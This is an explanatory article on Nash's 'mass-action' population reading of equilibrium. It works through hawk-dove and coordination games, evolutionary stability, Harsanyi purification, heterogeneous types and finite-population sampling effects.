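# Nash equilibrium as a stable state of randomly matched populations

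## The population reading of Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. It is the central concept of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. It is named after the American mathematician John Nash, who worked it out as a graduate student at Princeton in 1949 and 1950. Textbooks usually explain it through a few rational people reasoning about one another. Nash also had a second explanation, in which the participants come from populations, meet at random and learn from experience what works. On this account, the populations are in equilibrium when the share of people behaving each way has settled and nobody picked at random to play would gain by behaving differently.

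### Games, strategies and payoffs

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the standard definition of a finite game. The game has a set of players "or positions", a finite list of pure strategies for each, and a rule that gives every position a payoff for each combination of pure strategies. An individual fills a position, or role, such as buyer or seller, for one play. A pure strategy is one definite way of playing the role, such as offering ten pounds and walking away if the seller refuses. The payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for the person in the role. In an experiment it may be money, and in biology it is usually the expected number of surviving offspring. When chance affects the outcome, the relevant number is the expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

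Two small games show most of what can happen. In the coordination game, two people each choose A or B and want to match, like two walkers on a narrow path who must both keep left or both keep right. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

| Own strategy | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The other game is hawk-dove, a contest over a resource. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a Hawk fights until it is hurt or the opponent backs down, while a Dove retreats as soon as the opponent turns aggressive. In this example, the resource adds 2 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, which averages to −1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the resource and get 1 each.

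| Own strategy | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Both games are symmetric, meaning that the two roles have the same strategies and payoffs, so one table covers both roles. The payoffs are u(H,H) = −1, u(H,D) = 2, u(D,H) = 0 and u(D,D) = 1, where u(H,D) is the payoff to someone who plays Hawk against a Dove.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, for example A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A best reply is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given distribution of opponents' play. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.7, A earns 0.7 and B earns 0.3, so A is the best reply. If the opponent plays A with probability 0.5, both earn 0.5, so A, B and every mixture of them are best replies.

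A Nash equilibrium is a profile, meaning one strategy for each role, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. Nash also stated the condition in terms of pure strategies, and this version carries over to populations. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy with positive probability earns the highest payoff available in its role. This is because a mixture earns the average of what its components earn, so any weight on an inferior component pulls the average below the maximum. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, and that a symmetric game has at least one in which both roles use the same strategy.

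The coordination game has three equilibria: both play A, both play B, or both play each with probability one half. For hawk-dove, let p be the probability that the opponent plays Hawk. Hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p, and Dove earns 1 − p. These payoffs are equal, at 0.5, when p is one half, so the half-and-half mixture is a best reply to itself. There are also two pure equilibria, in which one role plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts no pure equilibria in hawk-dove, which is correct only if both players must use the same strategy. SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* counts both, under the game's other name, Chicken.

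The probabilities in a mixed strategy can also be read as shares of a population. A population state is the share of each population that uses each pure strategy. If 5,000 people out of 10,000 always play Hawk and the other 5,000 always play Dove, a person who meets one of them at random faces very nearly the same odds as against a single opponent who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two. The odds differ slightly because nobody in the population can meet themselves. The population state has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy, even though no individual randomizes.

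### Two readings in one thesis

The population reading goes back to *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), the doctoral thesis on which the 1951 article of the same title was based. Near the end of the thesis, Nash asked how equilibrium points might connect with anything observable, and he gave two answers.

One interpretation of equilibrium is for a game that people play only once. Nash argued that a rational prediction of rational play should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the published version of the December 1994 Nobel seminar, Eric van Damme pointed out that a theory of rational behaviour that prescribed anything else would be self-destroying. To deduce the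 prediction, the players must know the full structure of the game. Nash called this reading "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

It also runs into trouble with both example games. Two strangers who play the coordination game once cannot work out by reasoning alone whether to play A or B, because either choice is right if the other person makes it too. Nash knew of this difficulty and confined the reading mainly to games he called solvable, where players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. The coordination game is not solvable, because combining A from one equilibrium with B from the other produces a mismatch. For games like hawk-dove, John Harsanyi pointed out a different problem at the same seminar: a player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies. Someone who expects the opponent to play Hawk half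 the time earns 0.5 whatever they do, so they gain nothing by tossing a fair coin to decide.

Nash called his other interpretation of equilibrium "mass-action". People play the game repeatedly, and each role has its own population of participants. They need not know the structure of the game or have the ability or inclination for complicated reasoning. Nash assumed only that they gather evidence on how well the pure strategies open to them perform. The equilibrium no longer has to be unique, because a population of walkers can settle on keeping left without anyone deducing it. Nor does anyone have to randomize, because a half-and-half state in hawk-dove means that half the population plays Hawk and half plays Dove.

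### From experience to equilibrium

Nash argued for the mass-action reading in about a page. As an example, suppose that territory owners fill one role in hawk-dove and intruders fill the other, and that sixty per cent of the owners and thirty per cent of the intruders play Hawk.

Each play takes one participant at random from each population. Nash reasoned that, because individuals in different roles do not collaborate, the probability of any combination of pure strategies is the product of the strategies' shares in their populations. An owner-Hawk meets an intruder-Hawk with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. An owner-Hawk meets an intruder-Dove with probability 0.42, an owner-Dove meets an intruder-Hawk with probability 0.12, and two Doves meet with probability 0.28. This calculation depends on the random draw as much as on the lack of collaboration. If Hawks were matched with Doves more often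 than chance, the products would be wrong even if owners and intruders never communicated.

Because the probability of each pairing is the product of the two populations' shares, a population state is interchangeable with a profile of mixed strategies. An owner's expected payoff from Hawk depends only on the intruders' shares, and is the same as against a single intruder who randomizes in those proportions. In the example, an owner earns 2 − 3(0.3) = 1.1 from Hawk and 0.7 from Dove. An intruder, who faces more Hawks, earns 0.2 from Hawk and 0.4 from Dove.

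Nash takes participants to learn these expected payoffs as they accumulate evidence on their pure strategies. Owners learn 1.1 and 0.7, and intruders learn 0.2 and 0.4. They do not have to learn the other population's shares or payoffs, but they do have to learn about strategies they are not currently using. An owner who has only ever played Hawk has no personal record of what Dove would have earned them. Nash assumes that such an owner has accurate beliefs about Dove anyway, and how the owner forms those beliefs is a separate and harder question.

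He then argued that people who know the expected payoffs will use only the best strategies. The 40 per cent of owners who play Dove get 0.4 less per encounter than they would from Hawk, and the 30 per cent of intruders who play Hawk get 0.2 less than they would from Dove, so this state cannot be stable among experienced participants. In a stable state, every strategy still in use must earn the maximum for its role, which is the condition for an equilibrium point. In this game, one such state has all owners playing Hawk and all intruders playing Dove. An owner then gets 2 and would get 1 from Dove, while an intruder gets 0 and would get −1 from Hawk.

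Nash assumed that each pure strategy has a stable average frequency. He showed that if the participants have also learned what their strategies earn, the average play in the populations forms an equilibrium. He did not show that frequencies starting at 60 and 30 would settle. His argument also does not determine which equilibrium the populations reach. In the coordination game, it allows for everyone playing A, everyone playing B, or an even split.

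Nash cautioned that "we can only expect some sort of approximate equilibrium", because information is imperfect, people use it imperfectly, and the frequencies are not perfectly stable. Imperfect information can matter a good deal even in a simple game. If a single population plays hawk-dove among its own members, with 52 per cent Hawks instead of the equilibrium 50, Hawk earns 0.44 on average and Dove 0.48. A Hawk gets either −1 or 2 in each match, so a player would need thousands of matches with each strategy to be confident of a difference of 0.04. The population might therefore stay at 52 per cent for a long time without anyone having good reason to switch.

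*Finite-Population “Mass-Action” and Evolutionary Stability* (Bernergård and Wärneryd, 2011) connects Nash's remark about the frequencies with the fact that an individual in a finite population never faces exactly the average strategy, because their own choice is part of the average. The effect shrinks as the population grows, but it is enough to disrupt some equilibria at any finite size.

Nash thought his populations could be small. A partly erased line in his thesis allows this as long as the assumptions still hold, and he mentioned groups of interests in economics or international politics that are in a game without being aware of it. Streb (2015), in *Nash’s interpretations of equilibrium*, takes this to mean that the reading works with few participants if they do not notice their interdependence. That seems right in one respect. If a handful of firms each take the market as given, none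 of them will try to influence the others, which removes one difference between a small group and a large one. However, the small group still has fewer possible matches among its members.

### Stability against invaders

An even split in the coordination game and an even split in hawk-dove both satisfy Nash's condition, but they respond very differently to a disturbance. Biologists later based a definition on that difference. They usually considered a single population whose members fill both roles of a symmetric game, whereas Nash had imagined a separate population for each role.

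An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that earns strictly more than any small invading group when nearly everyone uses it. To state this exactly, let σ be the incumbent strategy, μ any different strategy, and ε the invaders' share of the population. Then σ is an ESS if, for every μ, the following inequality holds for all sufficiently small positive ε:

(1 − ε)u(σ,σ) + εu(σ,μ) > (1 − ε)u(μ,σ) + εu(μ,μ)

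The left side is what an incumbent earns in the mixed population, and the right side is what an invader earns. When ε is tiny, the first term on each side dominates, so σ must earn at least as much against itself as μ earns against σ. This means σ must be a Nash equilibrium strategy. The second terms matter only when the first terms are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an equivalent two-part test: no μ earns more against σ than σ does, and if some μ earns the same, then σ earns more against μ than μ earns against itself.

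Suppose a population playing hawk-dove is at its even split, and invaders who all play Hawk come to make up a tenth of it. The share of Hawks rises to 55 per cent, so Hawk earns 0.35 and Dove earns 0.45. The invaders earn 0.35, less than the incumbents, who are half Hawks and average 0.40. The invaders do worse because they have made Hawk more common, and Hawk does badly when Hawks are common. Now suppose the same share of invaders, all playing A, enters a population at the even split of a coordination game. The share playing A rises to 55 per cent, so A earns 0.55 and B earns 0.45. The invaders now earn more than the incumbents, who average 0.50.

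The same result holds for every invader. If μ puts probability m on Hawk, the half-and-half mixture earns 2(m − ½)² more against μ than μ earns against itself. That is positive unless m is one half, so the mixture is an ESS. In the coordination game, with m now the probability of A, the difference is −2(m − ½)², so the mixture fails against every invader. Everyone playing A is an ESS, and so is everyone playing B. Against a share ε of B-players, an A-player earns 1 − ε and a B-player earns ε, so A earns more as long as the invaders are less than half the population.

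A neutrally stable strategy, or NSS, meets the weaker version of the test, which replaces "strictly more" with "at least as much". Bernergård and Wärneryd give the example of a game that pays 1 whatever anyone does. Invaders always do as well as everyone else, so every strategy is an NSS and none is an ESS. Every ESS is an NSS, and every NSS is an equilibrium strategy, but an equilibrium strategy may be neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose S₁ and 1 each otherwise. Everyone playing S₂ is an equilibrium, since a lone switcher still gets 1. But two switchers can meet each other and get 2, so S₂ is neither an NSS nor an ESS.

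### Neglect, recovery and a dispute over credit

Almost nobody read Nash's population argument for four decades. His 1951 article kept the definitions, the theorems and a worked poker example, but omitted the section on interpretation. Harold Kuhn, a fellow student of Nash's at Princeton, told the Nobel seminar that the two readings appear in no other publication by Nash. It is unclear why they were left out, though Streb suspects that editors wanted to save space. The rationalistic reading became standard anyway, and the population reading survived only in scattered related ideas. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa allowed in their 1957 textbook that people might reach equilibria by trial and error. Streb finds an older precedent in Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described a monopolist searching for the best price without knowing the demand curve.

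Biologists came to the population view independently. R. A. Fisher had argued in 1930 that the sex ratio of many species settles near one to one because the rarer sex has more descendants, which is a strategic argument, though he did not call it one. R. C. Lewontin explicitly applied game theory to evolution in 1961. John Maynard Smith introduced the ESS in 1972, and his 1973 article with George Price, "The Logic of Animal Conflict", made it widely known. According to the account by Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein that Kuhn and colleagues printed, Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know how their concept related to Nash's. They are unlikely to have learned this from Nash's mass-action passage, which was "buried in his unpublished dissertation". Game theorists of the time thought of mixed strategies as conscious randomization, but for biologists the obvious interpretation was a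 mixture of types in a population.

The passage began to receive attention again in 1994. *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (Björnerstedt and Weibull, 1994), a working paper from that January, listed "mass-action" as a keyword. The same year, *Reading Cournot, Reading Nash*, by the historian Robert Leonard (1994), discussed the thesis and traced how economists came to attach both Cournot's and Nash's names to one concept. Nash shared the Nobel prize in economics that autumn, and at the December seminar Jörgen Weibull quoted the mass-action argument at length. Weibull (1994), a working paper on the interpretation, dates from the same month. Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, recalled that Leonard's pointer to the last chapter of the thesis "came as a big surprise".

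Young (2011), in *John Nash and evolutionary game theory*, holds that Nash's work laid the foundations of evolutionary game theory. Bernergård and Wärneryd say that Young, Leonard and Hofbauer all take the passage to describe a best-response dynamic, in which people keep switching to whatever does best against the current population. But they object that Nash "says nothing very explicit" about any process that leads to equilibrium. Nash's text supports their objection. He wrote that participants who know the payoffs will use only optimal strategies, but he did not say who switches, when, or how fast, and he had assumed stable frequencies before he introduced experience.

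Hofbauer gives a more careful version of the claim, that Nash's equilibria are the stationary points of such a process, where it would stop. He also shows that Nash's three proofs that equilibria exist correspond to three different dynamics. In the 1951 proof, for instance, a mapping shifts weight towards pure strategies that beat the current average, much as a population might. But Nash used the mapping to find a fixed point, not to describe how people behave.

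The even split in the coordination game is a stationary point and meets every condition in Nash's mass-action passage, yet any small invasion overturns it. Nash's account already included populations, random matching and learning from experience, but Maynard Smith and Price introduced the test against invaders. Bernergård and Wärneryd think a notion of evolutionary stability is implicit in Nash's account, but they reach it by treating his populations as finite and working out whom each member can meet.

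## Deciding which populations and types the players come from

Hawk-dove has three equilibria when each role has its own population, as in Nash's account, and only one when a single population fills both roles, as biologists usually assume. Anyone judging whether an observed pattern is an equilibrium must therefore first decide how many populations there are.

### One population or one for each role

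*Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) applies the equilibrium condition to a single population playing hawk-dove. If everyone plays Hawk, a player who switches to Dove raises their payoff from −1 to 0. If everyone plays Dove, a player who switches to Hawk raises it from 1 to 2. If both strategies are in use, they must earn the same payoff, so the only equilibrium has half the population playing each.

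The two pure equilibria disappear because a profile has a Hawk probability for each role, and with a single population these two probabilities are equal. If 60 per cent of the members play Hawk and nobody can tell which role they are in, then 60 per cent of the people in each role play Hawk. Such a population can represent only symmetric profiles, and "owners always fight, intruders always yield" is not symmetric. The coordination game keeps all three of its equilibria because they are all symmetric.

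In hawk-dove, the missing equilibria are the efficient ones. Everyone averages 0.5 in the half-and-half state, while an owner who fights and an intruder who yields get 2 and 0, an average of 1. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) describe buyers and sellers haggling over a house in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, where a Hawk insists on a favourable price. If all buyers insist and all sellers give way, every sale goes through and the buyers take most of the gain. In the mixed equilibrium, the two sides do equally well, but many sales fail because two Hawks meet.

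Arigapudi and colleagues distinguish the two models by whether players can condition their behaviour on their role, which they can do when each role has its own population but not when there is only one. This suggests a third possibility, a single population whose members can see their role. A strategy is then a rule such as "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder". If everyone follows that rule and fills each role half the time, each person's average payoff is 1. Someone who always played Hawk would get 2 as owner and −1 as intruder, averaging 0.5. Someone who always played Dove would get 1 and 0, also averaging 0.5, and someone who reversed the rule would average 0. The rule is the only best reply to itself, so a single population whose members can see their role can sustain the convention.

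The model should therefore depend on what the players can observe. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne 2004) has an exercise in which drivers from one population approach a crossing from different directions and each either stops or continues. If the drivers cannot distinguish their positions, the only equilibrium is a mixed one with some crashes. If they all notice which car is on the right, they have two roles and can settle on a rule of priority. The mixed state is still an equilibrium when roles are visible, because no driver gains by acting on their role while everyone else ignores it.

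Players can also be matched both within and across populations. Arigapudi and colleagues mention experiments in which each participant meets someone from the other population with probability κ and someone from their own with probability 1 − κ. Suppose everyone in population 1 plays Hawk and everyone in population 2 plays Dove. A member of population 1 then meets a Hawk with probability 1 − κ, and Hawk is a best reply only if that probability is at most one half. A member of population 2 meets a Hawk with probability κ, and Dove is a best reply only if that probability is at least one half. This state is therefore an equilibrium if and only if at least half of all matches are between the populations. How players are matched also affects whether the half-and-half state recovers from a disturbance, both in theory and in the laboratory, as later sections explain.

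### Coin-tossers and lifelong Hawks

A population can have a Hawk share of one half either because every member plays Hawk with probability one half in each match, or because half the members always play Hawk and the other half always play Dove. Biologists call the first kind of population monomorphic, because all its members follow the same strategy, and the second polymorphic.

Osborne treats the two as equivalent steady states because a stranger who meets one member once faces the same probability of each action in both, so the same equilibrium condition applies.

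Osborne's example of experts and customers shows why the polymorphic version is often more natural. A mechanic who sees a minor fault can recommend a minor repair or dishonestly recommend a major one. A customer who is told to get a major repair can accept or go elsewhere. Suppose that a fifth of faults are major, that a major repair costs 100, and that going elsewhere costs 130 for a major fault and 40 for a minor one. Suppose also that the mechanic earns 50 from an honest job and 80 from charging for a major repair on a minor fault. Osborne's formulas then give an honest share of 87.5 per cent among mechanics and a trusting share of 62.5 per cent among customers. Honest and dishonest mechanics both earn 46.25 on average. It is easier to imagine that one mechanic in eight is dishonest than that every mechanic decides at random whether to cheat.

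The equivalence no longer holds when people recognise one another. A coin-tosser's last move doesn't help predict their next one, but a lifelong Hawk or Dove reveals their type in one match. Someone who remembers opponents can play Dove against the Hawks, earning 0, and Hawk against the Doves, earning 2. That averages 1, twice what either fixed strategy earns, so the polymorphic state is then no longer an equilibrium.

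An observer who can follow individuals can also tell the two populations apart. Each person in the polymorphic population always plays the same strategy, while two observations of the same coin-tosser agree only half the time, although the total number of Hawks is about the same in both populations. Coin-tossers can also learn from experience with both strategies, which a lifelong Hawk cannot. In a small polymorphic population, a Hawk faces slightly fewer Hawks than a Dove does because people cannot meet themselves, while every coin-tosser has the same chance of facing a Hawk.

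Biologists have to decide whether a population is monomorphic or polymorphic before they can choose a test for stability. Kuhn and colleagues report that Selten and Hammerstein described two results at the 1994 Nobel seminar for a standard genetic model in which two genes influence behaviour. If no further mutation changes the frequencies of the pure strategies, the population is at a Nash equilibrium. A monomorphic population can be in such a state if and only if its common strategy is an ESS. Selten and Hammerstein thought Nash equilibrium was the more widely useful concept because polymorphism is common in nature.

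### Harsanyi's purification

Harsanyi worried that players in a mixed equilibrium have other best replies. This is also true in the polymorphic version, where a lifelong Hawk could become a Dove without lowering its expected payoff. Harsanyi told the seminar that this potential instability had led him to show that, once payoffs fluctuate slightly at random, "almost all" equilibria can be read as strict equilibria in pure strategies, in which each player has a single best reply.

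Harsanyi's 1973 theorem assumes that a payoff table leaves out each person's small private reasons for liking one strategy more than another. Others know only how these reasons vary across the population. In game theory, people who differ in this way are said to differ in type, which covers an individual's lasting private features, such as their payoffs. Almost every type strictly prefers one strategy and plays it, but the behaviour looks random to an opponent who cannot see types.

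Single-population hawk-dove shows how this works. Give each member a private bonus t for playing Hawk, spread evenly between 0 and some small number e. If the Hawk share is p, a person with bonus t earns 2 − 3p + t from Hawk and 1 − p from Dove, and so prefers Hawk exactly when t is greater than 2p − 1. The share of people whose bonus exceeds that threshold is 1 − (2p − 1)/e. In equilibrium this share must be p itself:

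p = 1 − (2p − 1)/e, which gives p = (1 + e)/(2 + e).

The threshold is then e/(2 + e). Only people whose bonus exactly equals the threshold are indifferent, and they make up a negligible share of a large population.

| Largest bonus e | Hawk share | Bonus above which people play Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.005 |

As e shrinks, the Hawk share tends to one half, the mixed equilibrium of the original game. It stays a little above one half because the bonus always favours Hawk. A bonus spread evenly on both sides of zero would leave the share at exactly one half.

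People are no longer indifferent because their bonuses vary. If everyone had the same bonus of 0.05, the Hawk share would be 0.525, almost the same as with private bonuses between 0 and 0.1, but everyone would again be indifferent. With the private bonuses, a person with no bonus loses 0.048 per match by playing Hawk, and a person with the largest bonus loses 0.052 by playing Dove. These losses shrink as the bonuses vary less. At e = 0.01, nobody loses more than about 0.005 per match by choosing wrongly, which few people would notice.

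### Which equilibria the theorem covers

The result applies to regular equilibria. Roughly, an equilibrium is regular if the equations that define it still have a solution close by after any small change in the payoffs. (Formally, a certain matrix of derivatives has a non-zero determinant at the equilibrium.) If each player's payoffs receive small independent shocks with a sufficiently smooth distribution, the disturbed games have pure equilibria whose overall pattern of play approaches the regular equilibrium as the shocks shrink. If a finite game's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, all its equilibria are regular with probability one.

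Exceptions usually involve an exact tie. In the earlier game that pays two people 2 each if both choose S₁ and 1 each otherwise, everyone choosing S₂ is one, because a person who switches to S₁ alone still gets 1. Suppose each person also gets a private bonus for choosing S₁, positive for half of them and negative for the other half. Those with positive bonuses would choose S₁ even if nobody else did. This raises the expected payoff from S₁ for everyone else, so when the bonuses are small enough, everyone chooses S₁ in the only remaining equilibrium, and none is left near the original one.

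The theorem covers the even split in the coordination game, even though any invasion overturns that state. If everyone has a private bonus for A, spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, then in one equilibrium 47.4 per cent play A. The share is below one half because, with the bonus, fewer players are needed for A to break even. Almost everyone in this equilibrium has a strict preference, so purification removes the indifference, but it doesn't make the population stable. Sandholm's *Evolution in Bayesian games II* studies the stability of purified equilibria separately.

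Games with several moves are harder because their payoff tables contain many ties. Plans that differ only in situations that never arise lead to the same outcome. In *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, Second Version*, Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris studied two players who repeatedly choose between cooperating and exploiting each other. They considered mixed equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the previous round, and gave each player a new private payoff shock every round. For almost all distributions of the shocks, none of these equilibria is the limit of equilibria with the same one-round memory in the game with shocks. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) used purifiability to distinguish among the equilibria of games with several moves.

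### Equilibrium when types differ widely

Purification concerns types whose payoffs are almost the same. Payoffs often differ more than that, and the equilibrium condition then has to apply to each type separately. In *Evolution in Bayesian Games I*, Ely and Sandholm (2004) consider a large population in which each payoff function belongs to a negligible fraction of the members. They describe behaviour by the distribution of strategies within each type. Averaging these distributions over types gives the aggregate distribution, which a randomly matched person faces. The population is in equilibrium when each type's behaviour is a best reply to the aggregate. This assumes that everyone knows the aggregate, though people may also differ in their beliefs about it.

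Ely and Sandholm show that if payoffs are spread smoothly enough across the population, then at any aggregate distribution of strategies the share of people with more than one best reply is zero, so nearly everyone has a single pure choice. Zusai (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations*, defines equilibrium in a way that also covers ties. In any group of types, everyone whose only best reply is a given strategy must use it, and only people for whom it is a best reply may use it. Those who have other best replies as well may use any of them.

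Suppose 60 per cent of a hawk-dove population get a bonus of 0.4 for playing Hawk and the rest get none. If everyone with the bonus plays Hawk and everyone else plays Dove, Hawk earns 0.2 before the bonus and Dove earns 0.4. People with the bonus prefer Hawk, which gives them 0.6, and the others prefer Dove, so the population is in equilibrium with 60 per cent Hawks. An analyst who had only the original payoff table would see Doves earning twice as much as Hawks and wrongly conclude that the Hawks should switch. With a bonus of 0.1, the equilibrium share of Hawks is 55 per cent. The people with the bonus are then indifferent, and eleven in twelve of them play Hawk.

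The aggregate share alone does not establish equilibrium either. In the example with the larger bonus, the share playing Hawk would still be 60 per cent if everyone without the bonus and a third of those with it played Hawk. But everyone without the bonus would then gain 0.2 by switching to Dove. Ely and Sandholm make the same point about auctions, where the distribution of bids does not show whether the item goes to the bidder who values it most.

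Zusai allows a payoff to depend on the opponent's type as well as strategy, so the aggregate can leave out something the players care about. If strong Hawks do more damage than weak ones, a population with a given share of Hawks is more dangerous when the strong play Hawk than when the weak do. Each type must then best-reply to the joint distribution of types and strategies.

### Whether the noise has to be there

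Purification explains mixed behaviour by private differences between players rather than by coin tosses, and one may doubt that suitable differences exist. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, criticise a close relative of Harsanyi's account, in which people base their choices on private information that has no bearing on payoffs. They find it hard to accept that deliberate behaviour depends on irrelevant factors. They add that if a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can upset the equilibrium. People who apply mixed equilibria also seldom say what the hidden factors are or show that they vary enough to produce the required shares.

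In Harsanyi's version, people's private reasons matter to them, so the complaint about irrelevance does not apply. His version is also less fragile. If every bonus in the e = 0.1 example rose by 0.1, the Hawk share would move from 0.524 to 0.571, a limited response to a real change in what people want.

The demand to identify the private factors is harder to meet. If only a tenth of a hawk-dove population liked fighting, the other nine tenths would still be indifferent at the half-and-half state, and four in nine of them would have to play Hawk for no particular reason. The private factors also have to be independent between opponents. Random matching ensures this for lasting personal traits in a large population, but not for bad weather that makes fighting more harmful for everyone on the same day.

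One reply is that some differences between people are more plausible than perfect uniformity. Ely and Sandholm consider it unlikely that the members of a large population all evaluate payoffs in precisely the same way. A second reply is that a weaker result needs weaker assumptions. In *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983), Robert Aumann and colleagues proved that under fairly weak conditions on players' information, a pure strategy can replace any mixed strategy with little effect on anyone's expected payoff, whatever the others do. People then need varied private information, but it need not affect their payoffs. However, their choices may be only approximately best, and they may lack the strict preferences that made Harsanyi's version attractive.

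But more diversity is not always better. *On Purification of Nash Equilibria of Large Games* (Carmona, 2004) corrected an earlier purification theorem for games with many players by showing that it holds only if there is a bound on how much payoffs differ. Without a common limit on how sharply payoffs respond to small changes in others' play, it can fail no matter how many players there are.

The exact form of the noise in payoffs matters most for stability. In *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg studied large populations of people who learn and have slightly different payoffs. They found that in games with three strategies for each player, an equilibrium's stability often depends on how those differences are distributed. A researcher can leave the distribution largely unspecified when checking whether a regular mixed equilibrium has a purified counterpart,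 but may have to measure it to predict whether a population will stay there.

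## Drawing the players, with and without replacement

A strategy's expected payoff depends on who meets whom as well as on the share of each strategy in the population. Nash's method of multiplying shares across populations is correct if every member of a population is equally likely to be drawn for its role and the draw of one player does not affect the draw of the other.

### One player from each population

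Both conditions are easy to meet when each role has its own population. If we number ten owners and ten intruders and roll a ten-sided die once for each side, all 100 possible pairs are equally likely. If six of the owners and three of the intruders play Hawk, 18 of the 100 pairs consist of two Hawks, so the probability that two Hawks meet is exactly the product of the two shares, 0.6 × 0.3. The populations don't need to be large for this to hold.

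Sampling with replacement returns each person to the pool before the next draw, so the same person can be drawn twice, while sampling without replacement keeps them out. The choice cannot affect a match that takes one person from each pool, since it never draws from the same pool twice. *Sharp Total Variation Bounds for Finitely Exchangeable Arrays* (Volfovsky and Airoldi, 2014) gives an exact formula for the most that replacement can change the probability of any event when the draws come from several pools. With one draw per pool, the formula gives zero. With two buyers from a pool of 100 and two sellers from another pool of 100, it gives 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02.

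In a whole round of simultaneous matches, drawing without replacement means that the owners' results are no longer independent. If all ten owners pair off with all ten intruders, an owner who meets one of the three Hawks leaves only two for the other nine owners. Each owner still has a 30 per cent chance of meeting a Hawk, so their expected payoffs are the same as before.

### Two players from one population

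In a single population of N people who play among themselves, nobody can meet themselves. Let x be the population state, so that Nx lists how many people use each strategy. Someone who uses strategy s is equally likely to meet any of the other N − 1 people. Those others include one fewer user of s than the population does. If e_s is the distribution that puts all its weight on s, the faced distribution, meaning the distribution of opponents' strategies that this person meets, is

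(Nx − e_s)/(N − 1).

The probability that a person meets their own strategy is therefore lower than that strategy's population share x_s by (1 − x_s)/(N − 1). The difference is largest for rare strategies. For example, the only Hawk in a population of ten never meets another Hawk, although Hawks are a tenth of the population.

In a hawk-dove population that is half Hawks, the correction has these effects:

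| Population size | Chance that a Hawk meets a Hawk | Chance that a Dove meets a Hawk | Hawk's expected payoff | Dove's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.515 | 0.495 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Finite Population Dynamics and Mixed Equilibria* (Alós-Ferrer, 2000) applies the same correction directly to payoffs. The corrected total is what s would earn against everyone in the population, minus u(s,s), the payoff from meeting oneself. For a Hawk in the population of ten, this is 5(−1) + 5(2) − (−1) = 6. Dividing by the nine possible opponents gives 0.667, which is both the expected payoff from one random match and the average payoff from playing everyone else once.

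A Dove who becomes a Hawk still meets the same other people, so the gain from switching is the difference between the Hawk and Dove payoffs against those people. This difference determines which mixed equilibria survive in a finite population. The table does not show it, because the Hawks and Doves in the table face different opponents.

### Several opponents from one pool

Some games take more than two players from the same population. Suppose 50 people out of 100 play A, and a game needs three players. Without replacement, the probability that all three play A is

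(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) = 0.121.

With replacement it is 0.5³ = 0.125. Each draw taken alone still has an even chance of producing an A-player, but every A-player who comes up leaves fewer for the later draws. The draws are therefore negatively correlated. If x is the share playing A, the covariance between two draws is

x(Nx − 1)/(N − 1) − x² = −x(1 − x)/(N − 1).

Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single draw, x(1 − x), gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1), whatever the share x. The correlation is about −0.01 in a population of 100. In a population of two, with one A-player and one B-player, it is −1 because the two draws always differ.

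In *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) use the two-person case to show why a theorem of Bruno de Finetti needs an infinite sequence. De Finetti proved that infinite sequences of draws whose order does not matter behave as if someone had first picked the population shares at random and then drawn independently from them. Uncertainty about the shares can make draws more alike than independent draws, but never less alike, so it cannot produce two draws that always differ.

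### How large the error can be

The chance of drawing someone twice limits how much difference replacement can make. If k people are drawn with replacement from a pool of N, any two draws produce the same person with probability 1/N. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, so the probability r of at least one repeat is at most k(k − 1)/(2N).

When no repeat occurs, the k people are distributed exactly as if they had come from draws without replacement. The two methods can differ only in the remaining cases, which have probability r. No event's probability can therefore differ between them by more than

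k(k − 1)/(2N).

For three draws from 100 people, this bound is 0.03. The actual difference in the probability of three A-players was 0.004.

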